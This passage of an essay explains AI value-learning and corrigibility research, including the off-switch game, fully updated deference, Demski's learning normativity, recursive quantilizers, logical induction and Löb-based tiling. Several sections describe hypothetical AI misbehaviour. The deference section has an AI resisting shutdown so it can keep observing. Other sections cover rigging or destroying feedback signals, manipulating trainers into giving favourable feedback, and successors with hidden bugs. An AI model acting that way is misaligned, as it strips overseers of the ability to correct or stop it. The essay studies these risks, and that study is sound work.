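R is the true reward that an agent following the proxy earns there, and β measures how reliably the designers pick proxies that work.

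Suppose the vacuum cleaner's designers tested it only in houses without rugs, and their reward function covers only dust and collisions. An ordinary agent treats the missing term as zero and drives over a delicate rug. An agent using inverse reward design infers that the designers would have written the same function whether or not they cared about rugs, because there were none in the test houses. It therefore remains uncertain about whether rugs matter and can plan cautiously. If crossing the rug saves 2 points of effort but has a 10 per cent chance of doing 10 points of damage, the agent gains 1 point on average but loses 8 at worst, so a sufficiently risk-averse agent goes round.

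According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the method reduced reward hacking in the original experiments. Reward hacking is when an agent scores well on the proxy by doing something the designers didn't want. The agent can also ask people about situations where it is very uncertain. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the agent proposes new test environments, such as a house with a rug, and the designers respond with a proxy. The agent treats each proxy as reliable only for the environments the designers were considering when they wrote it.

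All of this depends on the assumption about designers. If they copied their reward function from another project without testing it, the formula would still treat it as a careful choice, and the agent would draw false conclusions from it.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that watching people, for however long, isn't enough for an agent to learn the linking rule as well. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it.

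Suppose the owner always chooses bread over cake. She may want bread and choose well, want cake and reliably choose the worst option, or want neither and act from habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her further can't show which is right. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an agent does on her behalf, there is a reward function that fits her behaviour and makes the agent's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

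A learner can usually get around results of this kind, which computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems, by preferring simpler explanations, but that doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation. Two changes of sign turn a program for "wants bread, chooses well" into one for "wants the opposite, chooses as badly as possible", so the two are about equally long. The habit account is among the shortest of all, because it needs only a record of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann expect a realistic account to be longer, because it has to describe both her wants and her particular biases. Program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the realistic account the shortest. They therefore state these results for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed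 to define.

The owner's ninety answers of "A" were an example of this, since they fitted two opposite accounts of her. The result means that the learner needs some assumption about how wants lead to behaviour, which it can't get from the behaviour. Methods that assume people choose roughly well, with random slips, can still work on well-specified problems. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. They think people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

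It is hard to find an assumption about people's values that is safe to build into an AI. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter proposed that an AI should first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then provide that. The essay's author replied that this assumes people can be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that the assumption was false in his own case, because he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely.

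### Deferring to a person

Uncertainty about values can also give an agent a reason to let people stop it. In an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's utility, but the machine doesn't know what that is and has to learn it from her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple case in which a robot is considering an act worth U to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the act and wait, giving her the chance to switch it off.

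Suppose the household assistant thinks an act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to its owner, and that she knows which. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the assistant waits, she will allow the act when it is worth 10 and stop it when it is worth −6, so waiting has an expected value of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse if the person decides rationally, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad for her. They compare the result to the theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility, since the robot learns from her decision whether the act is good. A robot that thought her decision was random would have no such reason to wait.

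But people make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly 5 per cent of the time, whether the act is good or bad, waiting is worth ½ × 0.95 × 10 + ½ × 0.05 × (−6) = 4.6, still much better than the 2 from acting without asking. But an assistant that is certain the act is worth 10 gets 10 by acting and only 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 by waiting, so it acts. With these numbers, an assistant stops deferring once it is more than about 92 per cent confident that the act is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes do this. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool knows fairly well what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

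### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the prospect of learning can make an agent resist shutdown long before it has finished learning. Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions is right and that people know which. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the right one must be the second or the third.

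Suppose two functions remain, and the AI can achieve 100 by pursuing the right one, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by compromising between them. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want less efficiently and achieve 70 by the right function. Shutting down is better than guessing or compromising. But the AI can achieve 100 if it avoids being shut down, watches people until it knows which function is right, and then pursues that one. So it resists shutdown, even though it doesn't yet know what people want.

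If one of the three functions is right, people may end up better off because the agent resists. But if all three are wrong, as when the household assistant considered only A and B but its owner wanted C, the agent would grow confident in the wrong goal and stop deferring.

Making the AI believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right function might stop it from counting on future learning, but it would remove the AI's reason to defer. The AI deferred only because it took someone reaching for the off switch as a sign that it was wrong. The AI would also have a reason to resist changes to the rule by which it learns values, much as an agent with a fixed utility function resists changes to that function.

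Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, disputed the argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky reported in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He said an AI could become certain of a terrible utility function only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero, which they should never do. If they excluded the true function but included one that gave people 99.9 per cent of the value, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. Russell also argued that "avoid shutdown and keep observing" is an act that might do harm, so unless the AI was sure the plan was harmless, it would do better to announce it and let people decide.

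Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He added that the AI can foresee that point and protect itself until then. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to state would end up far from what they value. According to the article, the central disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

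Russell is right about probabilities of zero, and right that the argument matters only if the AI's final conclusion is bad. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows how that conclusion could be bad even if every candidate starts with a probability above zero. When two accounts of a person predict the same behaviour, watching her never changes the odds between them. The AI would keep the odds its designers gave it and act on an average weighted by them. To avoid this, the designers need a good rule for linking behaviour to values, as well as a wide range of candidates.

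### The rule that links evidence to values

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, claimed that nobody had proposed a meta-rule for value learning that would work even in principle. His claim covered meta-rules for identifying limited tasks, such as making a single strawberry with advanced nanotechnology and then stopping, although he saw no strong reason to think those must be complicated. If the rule is "maximise the first function if a future signal reads 1 and the second if it reads 2", the AI has a reason to set the signal itself, so the process is riggable. If people press a button whenever something goes wrong, the AI may destroy the button, or the people may not notice the harm until it is too late.

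He saw the same problem one level up, where an AI would learn the rule. It might learn that something good has happened whenever people smile. That rule could work well during testing and fail badly once the AI had more power, and people might have no warning unless they could read the rule.

In the 2022 exchange, Russell rejected the complaint that value learning merely moves the problem up a level. He argued that finding the square root of a trillion-digit number in one's head is hopeless, but writing a program to do it and proving the program correct is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves. But the comparison is weakened by the lack of a test for conclusions about what people value. A mathematician can prove the program correct because a square root can be checked by squaring it, whatever method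 produced it. Designers can check the rule for learning values against cases where they are confident of the answer, but if they expect to find faults after the agent is running, they need a way for people's feedback to change how the agent interprets feedback.

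## Can people correct every level of the learning process?

Designers who expect to find faults in a running system need to be able to correct its answers, the way it learns from corrections, and whatever controls that learning. Demski has tried to describe a system that would allow all of this, so that every standard in it could be revised. He calls the project learning normativity, where "normativity" means roughly what people express with the word "should".

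*Learning Normativity* distinguishes this from two better-known projects. Value learning looks for values that a system could maximise, but Demski thinks norms come out of complex negotiation between people and need not maximise anything. Imitation learning copies what people do, including their mistakes. Demski lists requirements for a better system, then sketches a design to show that they aren't plainly impossible to meet.

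### From one imperfect measure to many levels

The list starts from the familiar problem that designers can't write a loss function they would be happy for a system to optimise. The system therefore has to learn from people's feedback, but any piece of feedback may be wrong.

A learner can allow for occasional errors in feedback by treating it as uncertain. In a Jeffrey update, the trainer states how probable a label is, such as a 90 per cent chance that a picture shows a cat. With virtual evidence, the trainer states only how strongly the feedback supports a label. Suppose the household assistant's owner calls her dinner lovely, and the trainer judges that she is three times as likely to say this if she enjoyed it. If the assistant had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she enjoyed it, it moves to 75 per cent. If it had put the chance at 10 per cent because it saw her scrape most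 of the meal into the bin, it moves only to 25 per cent. In both methods, later evidence can outweigh the feedback.

But if the owner praises every dinner out of politeness and the assistant treats a hundred compliments as independent evidence, it will become almost certain of something false. It needs to be able to change its interpretation of all the compliments. Demski calls this reinterpretable feedback. He points out that people often say "weird" when they mean "unusual" and sometimes when they mean "bad", or say they don't understand an argument when they mean they don't endorse it. The feedback should also remain usable when the system's concepts change. If a system decides the distinction between fruit and vegetables isn't useful, it shouldn't lose everything it learned from those labels.

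A system that learns what feedback means can't have a fixed formula for turning feedback into scores. It must learn the formula too, and how to judge such formulas, and so on upwards. For the household assistant, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the assistant could learn |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tonight's dinner was too salty |
| 2 | The owner cares more about health than taste |
| 3 | Her compliments are weak evidence of what she cares about |
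| 4 | Watching what she eats is a good way to find out what her compliments are worth |

Demski wants the system to be able to learn at every level. But people can give feedback on only a few levels, and an assistant with no idea how to interpret its owner's answers can't learn much from them. So what the system learns at one level has to help at the others. For example, a preference for simple explanations is useful at almost every level. The lesson "don't pressure your owner into an answer" applies both when the assistant asks about dinner and when it asks how to interpret the owner's remarks about dinner.

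Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels, because people thinking abstractly often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He asked what the higher levels were for if people could say nothing useful at, say, level six. Demski replied that the system can handle feedback at any level without needing it at every level, just as Bayes' rule lets a reasoner update on any proposition although she observes only a few. Demski added that if people fail at level six because they can't hold that many levels in mind, the system should work out what they would have said with a better memory. I don't think this fully answers Shah, because the system would need to be good at extrapolating from people before it had learned how.

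### Why one supervising level isn't enough

Sometimes a trainer can see that a system reached the right answer in a bad way. For example, the assistant's leading question might happen to get the truth. Demski therefore asks for process-level feedback, meaning feedback on how a system reached its conclusion.

The obvious way to give a Bayesian learner such feedback is to rule out a bad hypothesis directly, but this doesn't teach the learner anything about similar hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses both recommend flattery, one through compliments and the other through gifts. Each has a probability of 20 per cent, and other hypotheses share the remaining 60. If the trainer rules out the hypothesis about compliments, the learner rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, and the hypothesis about gifts rises from 20 to 25.

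*Learning Normativity* finds the same fault in Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian learning whose hypotheses are computer programs. Programs that begin with the same code can be closely related, but deleting a bad one makes the others more probable rather than less. People would have to find every bad hypothesis themselves, and many would be too complicated for them to recognise.

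First-level theories would predict what the owner wants, and people would label some of them good or bad. A second level of theories could then generalise from those labels by predicting them. Suppose the trainer labels several first-level theories bad because they recommend lying to the owner, and in every example the owner noticed the lie. Two second-level theories fit these labels equally well: "theories that recommend lying are bad" and "theories that recommend lies the owner will notice are bad". A trainer who examined the second one would see what was wrong with it, but couldn't label it bad, because the system accepts labels only for first-level theories.

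Adding a third level to judge the second would leave nothing to judge the third. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* therefore calls for whole-process feedback, which can reach every part of the system that adapts, including the part that interprets feedback. Demski wants a single level that can accept feedback about itself.

One commenter thought this might be fairly easy to build. The system could keep a log of its thoughts, and a component could read the log and modify the system, sometimes including itself. The commenter saw a risk that the system would accidentally remove its own ability to make further improvements. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years to solve, but said part of the difficulty was meeting all the requirements at once, since easy answers to each might not work together.

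### Hypotheses that judge one another

If there is only one level, we have to use the hypotheses to evaluate each other and themselves. Demski suspects this conflicts with Bayes' rule, and a small example shows how.

Suppose three theories about the owner, X, Y and Z, start equally probable. X and Z each predict an 80 per cent chance that she will say thank you tonight, while Y predicts 20 per cent. Y also implies that Z is manipulative, so the learner reduces Z's weight by Y's share of the probability, which is one third. Z keeps two thirds of its weight, so X counts 1.5 times as much as Z.

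The owner says thank you. By Bayes' rule, Y's share falls to one ninth, while X and Z rise to four ninths each. Z now keeps eight ninths of its weight, so X counts for only 1.125 times as much as Z. Yet X and Z predicted the thank-you equally well, so under Bayes' rule it can't change the ratio between them. The ratio changed here because the thank-you made Z's critic less credible.

A theory that judges itself causes further trouble. Suppose a theory implies that its own judgements are completely trustworthy. A learner that trusts the theory accepts this endorsement and keeps trusting it, while a learner that distrusts the theory ignores the endorsement and keeps distrusting it. Both are fixed points, and the theory gives the learner no reason to prefer one. A rule for combining such judgements would have to say how the learner chooses between fixed points, and how it revises all the judgements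 together when new evidence arrives.

### Quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at a design starts from the idea that a system shouldn't fully trust whatever measure it has. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to build in this caution when she worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of safe AI. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), describes an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it accidentally causes a crash. Her alternative, the quantilizer, picks an option that scores well on the measure without searching for the one that scores highest.

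A quantilizer needs a measure V, a "safe" distribution S over possible choices, and a fraction q. S might describe what people usually do, which may be mediocre but rarely causes a catastrophe. The quantilizer ranks the choices in S by V, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

Suppose S contains 1,000 equally likely trading plans, and one of them would crash the market. If that plan makes the most money, a maximiser is certain to choose it. A quantilizer with q = 10 per cent chooses at random among the 100 most profitable plans, so its risk is 1 per cent. In general, if a plan drawn at random from S has probability c of causing a catastrophe, the quantilizer's probability of causing one is at most c/q, whatever is wrong with V. Lowering q makes the quantilizer more selective but raises this limit in proportion, so with q at 1 per cent, the risk in this example could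 be as high as 10 per cent.

### Systems that choose their successors

The measure and the safe distribution still have to come from somewhere. In a recursive quantilizer, the system learns both by quantilizing again. Demski's revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), selects among question-answering systems. Someone can ask such a system an ordinary question, or ask it how to choose a better question-answering system. The procedure runs as follows:

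1. People supply a safe distribution over question-answering systems and a measure that scores each system using their recorded feedback.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution over systems.
3. The procedure draws two systems from the new distribution. It asks one for a safe distribution over possible successors and the other for a measure to score them.
4. A quantilizer uses the two answers to select a successor. Repeating the draws many times gives the next distribution.
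5. The procedure repeats steps 3 and 4 until another round makes no difference.

Suppose the people's measure gives a household assistant up to 100 points for agreeing with its owner's recorded remarks, taken literally. After the first selection, the procedure draws systems P and R. P proposes four successors and considers them equally safe. R supplies a measure that gives little weight to compliments, because it has noticed that the owner praises everything. With q = 50 per cent, the quantilizer keeps two of the four:

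| Proposed successor | Score if remarks are taken literally | Score by R's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Asks leading questions | 97 | 60 |
| Fishes for compliments | 95 | 40 |
| Asks open questions | 88 | 95 |
| Watches what she eats | 82 | 88 |

The successors in the bottom two rows rank highest by R's measure, and each has an even chance of being selected. A literal reading of the remarks would have selected the top two instead. The choice also matters for the next round, because the selected successor may supply the measure or the candidates for it.

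Demski imagines that R would learn its skill from recorded feedback, including many human answers to questions and labels for both whole systems and particular steps in their reasoning. Some of the labelled systems would be toy examples built to show bad behaviour. Systems that do well at the start should therefore have learned something about judging other systems. A separately drawn system supplies the measure, so no system judges itself.

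Demski wants the system to be able to reinterpret feedback but never to ignore it. The first selection always applies the feedback literally. If people see the assistant mopping at three in the morning and record a complaint, the first measure can reject systems that mop at that hour and systems that fail to mark others down for it. Later rounds can then interpret the complaint more intelligently, since the owner may have objected to the noise rather than to clean floors.

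An earlier version in *Learning Normativity* judged the first systems only by what they eventually led to. A harmful system could therefore choose successors that looked innocent but contained subtle bugs, and be gone by the time people inspected the final systems. People could reject it in the starting distribution, but the learner would not generalise from that rejection. In the revised version, feedback on how systems reason applies from the first selection.

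Running all these rounds in full would take far too much computing power. Demski borrows a shortcut from iterated amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scheme, a person repeatedly answers questions with a model's help, and a new model learns to imitate the result. In Demski's, a faster model would learn to imitate each new distribution before the next round begins. Christiano's scheme keeps a person in charge of the reasoning at every stage, which may make it safer but could limit it to problems that people know how to break down. Recursive quantilizers could replace human ways of reasoning with better ones, provided the new ways score well enough in earlier rounds.

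### Risks that build up over many rounds

By the end of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski suspects that quantilizers are the wrong starting point. A quantilizer limits the risk from one choice, but this design makes a long series of choices. If each round carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, a hundred independent rounds carry a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The total would stay below 2 per cent if each round carried half the risk of the one before. That could happen if each generation was much better than the last at recognising catastrophes, but Demski doesn't know how to show that it would be.

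Small errors can also grow. If the procedure had drawn a system that took compliments literally instead of drawing R, the next generation would have fished for compliments and might have supplied measures that rewarded this behavior. Nothing in the procedure itself would correct the values. Demski hopes for what he calls a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from which each generation corrects more errors than it adds. The starting systems must already be quite good to fall within that range.

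The safe distribution may not guarantee this. Suppose one candidate system in 1,000 has the right values, and one in 100 has different values that are just as consistent. For a good chance of selecting the right one, we need q to be about 0.001. But c is at least 0.01, so the limit on the probability, c/q, is at least 10, which gives no protection because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

Demski suggested drawing only candidates close to the current system, so that the procedure would only have to improve a good system, not find one among random programs. It would stop when it could no longer reliably identify an improvement. Deciding what counts as close is difficult, because a single changed sign in the code can reverse a system's values. Comparing answers would catch this, but a system could give the same answers while favouring successors with reversed values. The comparison would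 therefore have to include the successors' answers, and perhaps those of their successors.

### Whether early feedback fixes the meaning of later feedback

Shah's main concern about the design was that early feedback would determine how the system interpreted later feedback. If early feedback taught it to ignore criticism, later criticism wouldn't help. He saw a dilemma for any system meant to learn at all levels: if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can do lasting damage, but if it doesn't, it's hard to see how the system could get better at interpreting feedback over time.

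Demski proposed putting all the feedback in one pool and, ideally, restarting training whenever people add to it. The first round selects systems using a literal reading of everything in the pool. Those systems interpret the same feedback a little better, and each later generation improves on the last. New feedback therefore counts from the first round, just as older feedback does. Demski accepts that constant restarts would be impractical, but thinks real training could approximate them.

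Shah wasn't persuaded, because he thought the first selection might still settle on a bad way of reading the whole pool, and the two of them didn't resolve the disagreement. Restarting does seem to answer the worry about order, but Shah is right that the first, literal reading still matters a great deal. If 90 of the owner's 100 remarks are polite untruths, that reading favours systems that believe them, whatever order she made them in. The design therefore works only if enough systems like R get through the first selection.

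Shah and Demski also disagreed about whether anyone needs a system that can learn at every level. Shah thought a fixed way of reading feedback could be good enough for systems well beyond human ability, as long as designers noticed when it began to fail and replaced it. Researchers often assume Boltzmann rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose options that are better for them. Demski objected that a very capable learner using this rule would conclude that the most common choice is the best one. If seven people in ten get a puzzle wrong in the same way, it would infer that they want the wrong answer. Shah replied that a model can learn a more sensible interpretation than the rule used to train it, much as a language model can learn to follow instructions as people intend them.

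Demski thinks the hard part is knowing when to replace the rule. He cited the language model GPT-3 as a system that may contain more knowledge than its output reveals, because it imitates people who know less. Designers who misjudge a system's ability may keep using a method that no longer works. I think this is a good reason to want more than one fixed rule, but it doesn't show that a system has to learn at every level.

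### Prices and traders

A quantilizer also has to find one system that is good at everything. Demski would prefer something that could combine many partial experts and make beliefs more central. He later turned to logical induction, which has both features.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses uncertainty about things a reasoner could in principle work out. Someone may know which program a computer is running but not have had time to calculate its output. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Since 1 + 1 = 2 implies every mathematical truth, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the 87,653rd digit of pi as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An AI examining its own learning rule is in a similar position, because it may have the code and still not know what the code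 will do.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. Traders buy and sell shares while a slow process proves statements one at a time. A trader is a strategy for betting on some pattern, and it can specialize in one narrow subject.

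Suppose the market prices "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents for a long series of distant digits. Only about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader sells one share for each of 1,000 digits. It takes in $300 and pays out $1 for each of the roughly 100 digits that are 7s, making a profit of about $200. If the price stayed at 30 cents, the trader's profits would grow without limit. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trading strategy a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so the price has to settle near 10 cents.

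Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this criterion and prove that many signs of good reasoning follow from the criterion. They describe the algorithm as impractical because it uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't decide what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that might take are poor.

### Inserting a trader

In a market like this, a trainer could correct the system by adding a trader. She might add one that sells shares in "flattering the owner is acceptable", which would push their price down. Demski says that a system accepts complete feedback if the trainer can add any trader she likes.

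She can also correct other traders. If one trader keeps buying ten shares in every plan that involves flattery, she can add a trader that predicts these purchases and sells ten shares each time, which cancels their effect. Demski adds that designers could make this easier by letting the trainer change traders' weights directly, or by letting traders bet on each other's weights. A trader can then judge both conclusions and methods, so the distinction between the two kinds of judgment largely disappears.

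A trainer who can only send rewards can't rule out wireheading hypotheses or the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good. With complete feedback, she can insert a trader that bets against these hypotheses.

Such a system may also act on feedback before it arrives. If it predicts that the trainer will soon say that standing still is best, it stands still immediately. Demski suggests that the trainer could avoid this by planning to say "stand still from now until I tell you otherwise", which gives the system no reason to stop earlier.

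Complete feedback does not guarantee safety. A trader that starts with enough influence might lead the system to manipulate the trainer into giving feedback that increases the trader's influence. The trainer would have to notice this and bet against it. Demski claims only that complete feedback is in some sense necessary, because without it the trainer could never correct some harmful hypotheses.

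### Corrections that compete with accuracy

Byrnes saw a conflict between complete feedback and the process that keeps a system's beliefs accurate. Training continually adjusts the system to reduce its errors, so if people edit its beliefs in a way that increases those errors, training may bypass the edit.

Suppose the trainer inserts a trader into the market to buy shares in "the sky is green" at any price. Traders that have seen the sky will sell to it and profit whenever an observation settles the bet. The inserted trader will eventually run out of money unless the trainer keeps giving it more. Byrnes therefore thinks it would be a mistake to protect people by, for example, giving an AI false beliefs about biological weapons, and that a better system would know the truth and choose not to share it. Demski agreed that it makes sense for a system to be able to refuse.

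Byrnes didn't object to using feedback to choose between predictions that would each come true if the system made them. Training for accuracy doesn't favour any of them, so it doesn't work against the trainer's choice.

Earlier in the exchange, Demski had argued that feedback on accuracy isn't enough even for a system that only makes predictions. People act on its predictions, so the system could learn to influence the world through them, and checking whether the predictions came true wouldn't reveal this. His argument explains why a trainer would want to correct more than errors of fact, but not how her corrections would last.

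I think Byrnes's objection matters most for the hypotheses that Demski most wants to rule out. It matters there because those hypotheses make accurate predictions. An assistant that takes its owner's values to be whatever she says they are will correctly predict even the answers she gives under pressure. A trader that follows this hypothesis will profit from those predictions, so the trainer has to reduce the trader's influence on decisions while keeping its predictions accurate. That may be possible if the system keeps "she will say A" separate from "she wants A". But observation can settle only bets on the first statement, so something else has to settle bets on the second.

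The mathematics for this doesn't exist yet. When a commenter asked Demski to spell out how inserting a trader would work as feedback, he agreed that the idea needed a better write-up. Existing theorems limit how badly a Bayesian learner will predict its observations, but *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* notes that they don't cover feedback on hypotheses. Demski thinks a modified logical induction criterion could fill this gap. He also doesn't know whether a system can avoid both ignoring feedback and manipulating it. A system that regards some future feedback as corrupt may change itself to ignore that feedback, which would be disastrous if it were wrong, while one that trusts all future feedback may manipulate people into giving the feedback it wants.

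### What stays fixed

Each of Demski's designs keeps several assumptions, and he doesn't claim to remove them all. In the recursive quantilizer, people supply the first distribution and the first measure, and the procedure always selects successors by quantilizing. In the market, the trading rules, the way bets pay out, and the trainer's right to insert traders are fixed. Later learning can change how the system interprets a complaint, but it can't change the rule that the first selection takes the complaint literally.

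Jérémy, who reviewed the agenda with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, argued that a single level that judges itself would stop the regress but depend heavily on its starting beliefs. Two such systems could examine themselves carefully and still reach different conclusions about what feedback means. The reviewers also doubted Demski's example of language, because there is no single correct way to use it. For example, newspapers and novels have different standards for handling facts. If norms vary like this, different conclusions aren't always a sign of error, and agreement can't be used as a test of correctness.

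Another commenter on *Learning Normativity* proposed a system that starts by assuming someone is trying to communicate with it. The system would treat feedback as a message and infer what a person would have meant by it. It could even treat its own source code the same way, so that if it found a mistake, it would try to infer what the programmers had intended. An agent with a fixed utility function has no reason to do this when it finds a missing minus sign. Demski liked the idea but worried that it would build in one model of communication that the system might never move beyond. The commenter largely agreed that no theory yet showed how the system could do so.

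These starting points are less restrictive than a frozen standard. A frozen standard determines whether every proposed change is accepted, whereas in the recursive quantilizer, later measures can overrule people's first measure. The starting assumptions still have to be good enough for later corrections to improve on them. The trainer's privileges are harder to revise safely. A burglar with her password could insert traders too, and an assistant that had learned to doubt her feedback might be protecting her from the burglar or shutting her out. Demski wants the system to learn which feedback is legitimate, and in particular not to trust feedback it would get by manipulating people. The system would have to judge feedback it hasn't yet received, and the beliefs that feedback would leave it with.

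## When should an agent trust its own future judgement of what is good?

Suppose the household assistant expects to be sure by next month that its owner cares about A. Whether it should start pursuing A now depends on what will change its mind. If the owner will give it a written list of her priorities, its later view will probably be better than its present one. If a visitor will talk it into A regardless of what she wants, its later view will be no better and perhaps worse.

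### The reflection principle

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for how a rational person's present beliefs should relate to her later ones. For any claim X,

P_now(X | P_later(X) = r) = r.

On the supposition that she will later give X a probability of r, she gives it a probability of r now. Averaging over the possible values of r leads to a second equation:

P_now(X) = E_now[P_later(X)].

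A Bayesian waiting for evidence automatically meets this second condition. As Garrabrant and colleagues explain, her current probability is already an average of the probabilities she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a probability of 0.3 and plans to consult some advisers. One group would raise the probability to 0.9 a quarter of the time and lower it to 0.1 otherwise, which averages to the original 0.3. The other group would raise it to 0.9 whether or not the claim is true.

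| | Advisers who track the truth | Advisers who always persuade |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending at 0.9 if the claim is true | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of ending at 0.9 if the claim is false | about 4% | 100% |
| Average later probability | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability the claim deserves if the agent ends at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Both equations fail with the persuaders. The agent's belief would shift whether or not the claim was true, so the later belief isn't a response to evidence about the claim, and the agent should stay at 0.3.

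The equations show that the agent's current belief doesn't match the one it expects to hold later, but not which of the two is wrong. If the agent learned that the advisers had a sound proof of the claim, it could also predict that it would become more confident, and it should then raise its probability today. So the agent needs to know why it will change its mind, as well as by how much.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that meeting the second equation isn't enough for trust either. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 0.5 might expect its later self to be certain the claim is true if it is false, and certain it is false if it is true. The later probability would average 0.5, as the equation requires, but the later belief would be wrong in both cases.

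People have good reasons to break van Fraassen's rule. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, Demski remarks that he wouldn't defer to his future self a year from now about what he had for lunch yesterday, because he will have forgotten. Dreaming, tiredness and drunkenness can also impair people's judgement, and a contract that someone signs while drunk may not be enforceable.

When X is a claim about values, such as "A is what matters", the second equation amounts to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. If an agent can predictably shift its own conclusion about such a claim, its learning process is riggable.

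### Agents that need a proof

An agent could be stricter and defer to its later self only if it can prove that its later self will be right. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in 2013, in work on what they called tiling. A property tiles if an agent that has it won't choose to remove it from itself or its successors, so that it repeats from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's description of a later tiling project, identifies self-trust as the bottleneck, because an agent that trusts its future actions has no reason to tamper with them.

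A theorem of the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. Let T be a consistent proof system of the usual kind, strong enough for arithmetic, and write □φ for "T proves φ". Trusting T means accepting □φ → φ for every statement φ. Löb's theorem is that T can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ outright. The argument runs as follows:

1. Build a statement ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Gödel's technique for making statements refer to themselves allows this.
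2. T can now prove □ψ → □φ. A proof of ψ is as good as a proof of "□ψ → φ", and anyone holding a proof of ψ can also prove □ψ. Together these yield a proof of φ.
3. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ. Joining this to step 2 gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ.
4. T can therefore prove □ψ as well, and from that and ψ it proves φ.

Let φ be "0 = 1". If T could prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1 and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

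Now suppose the assistant may switch on a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor takes an action whenever it proves that action safe. The assistant must therefore infer that an action is safe from the fact that the successor will have proved it safe, even for actions the assistant hasn't yet thought of. If both use the same proof system, Löb's theorem blocks this inference. The assistant could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor would face the same limit, so the systems would get weaker with each generation.

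*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) attributes the difficulty to giving a second agent general permission to act on its own judgement. The first agent must affirm in advance every judgement the second might make, though it can't affirm even the soundness of its own reasoning. The problem becomes much easier if the second agent may only think and the first does all the acting. For successors that act on their own, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had found two partial solutions. In each, every agent in an endless sequence can use a proof to justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power.

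*Working through a small tiling result* suggests what goes wrong, using a toy case in which a program is good if it takes a chocolate and approves only good successors. If the approval rule could certify itself, applying it to a program that refuses chocolate would produce a contradiction by Löb's theorem. The paper attributes this to requiring a proof of fixed length to guarantee that future proofs of any length are reliable. It suggests instead proving something about how the agent will treat each new successor as it arises.

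An agent that trusts its future self without reasons can put off a task forever, a problem *Embedded Agency* calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose the assistant must renew its owner's prescription at some point and trusts, without any grounds, that it will do so later. Each day it can leave the job to the next day by the same reasoning, so the prescription never gets renewed, even though the assistant's belief on any single day doesn't contradict itself.

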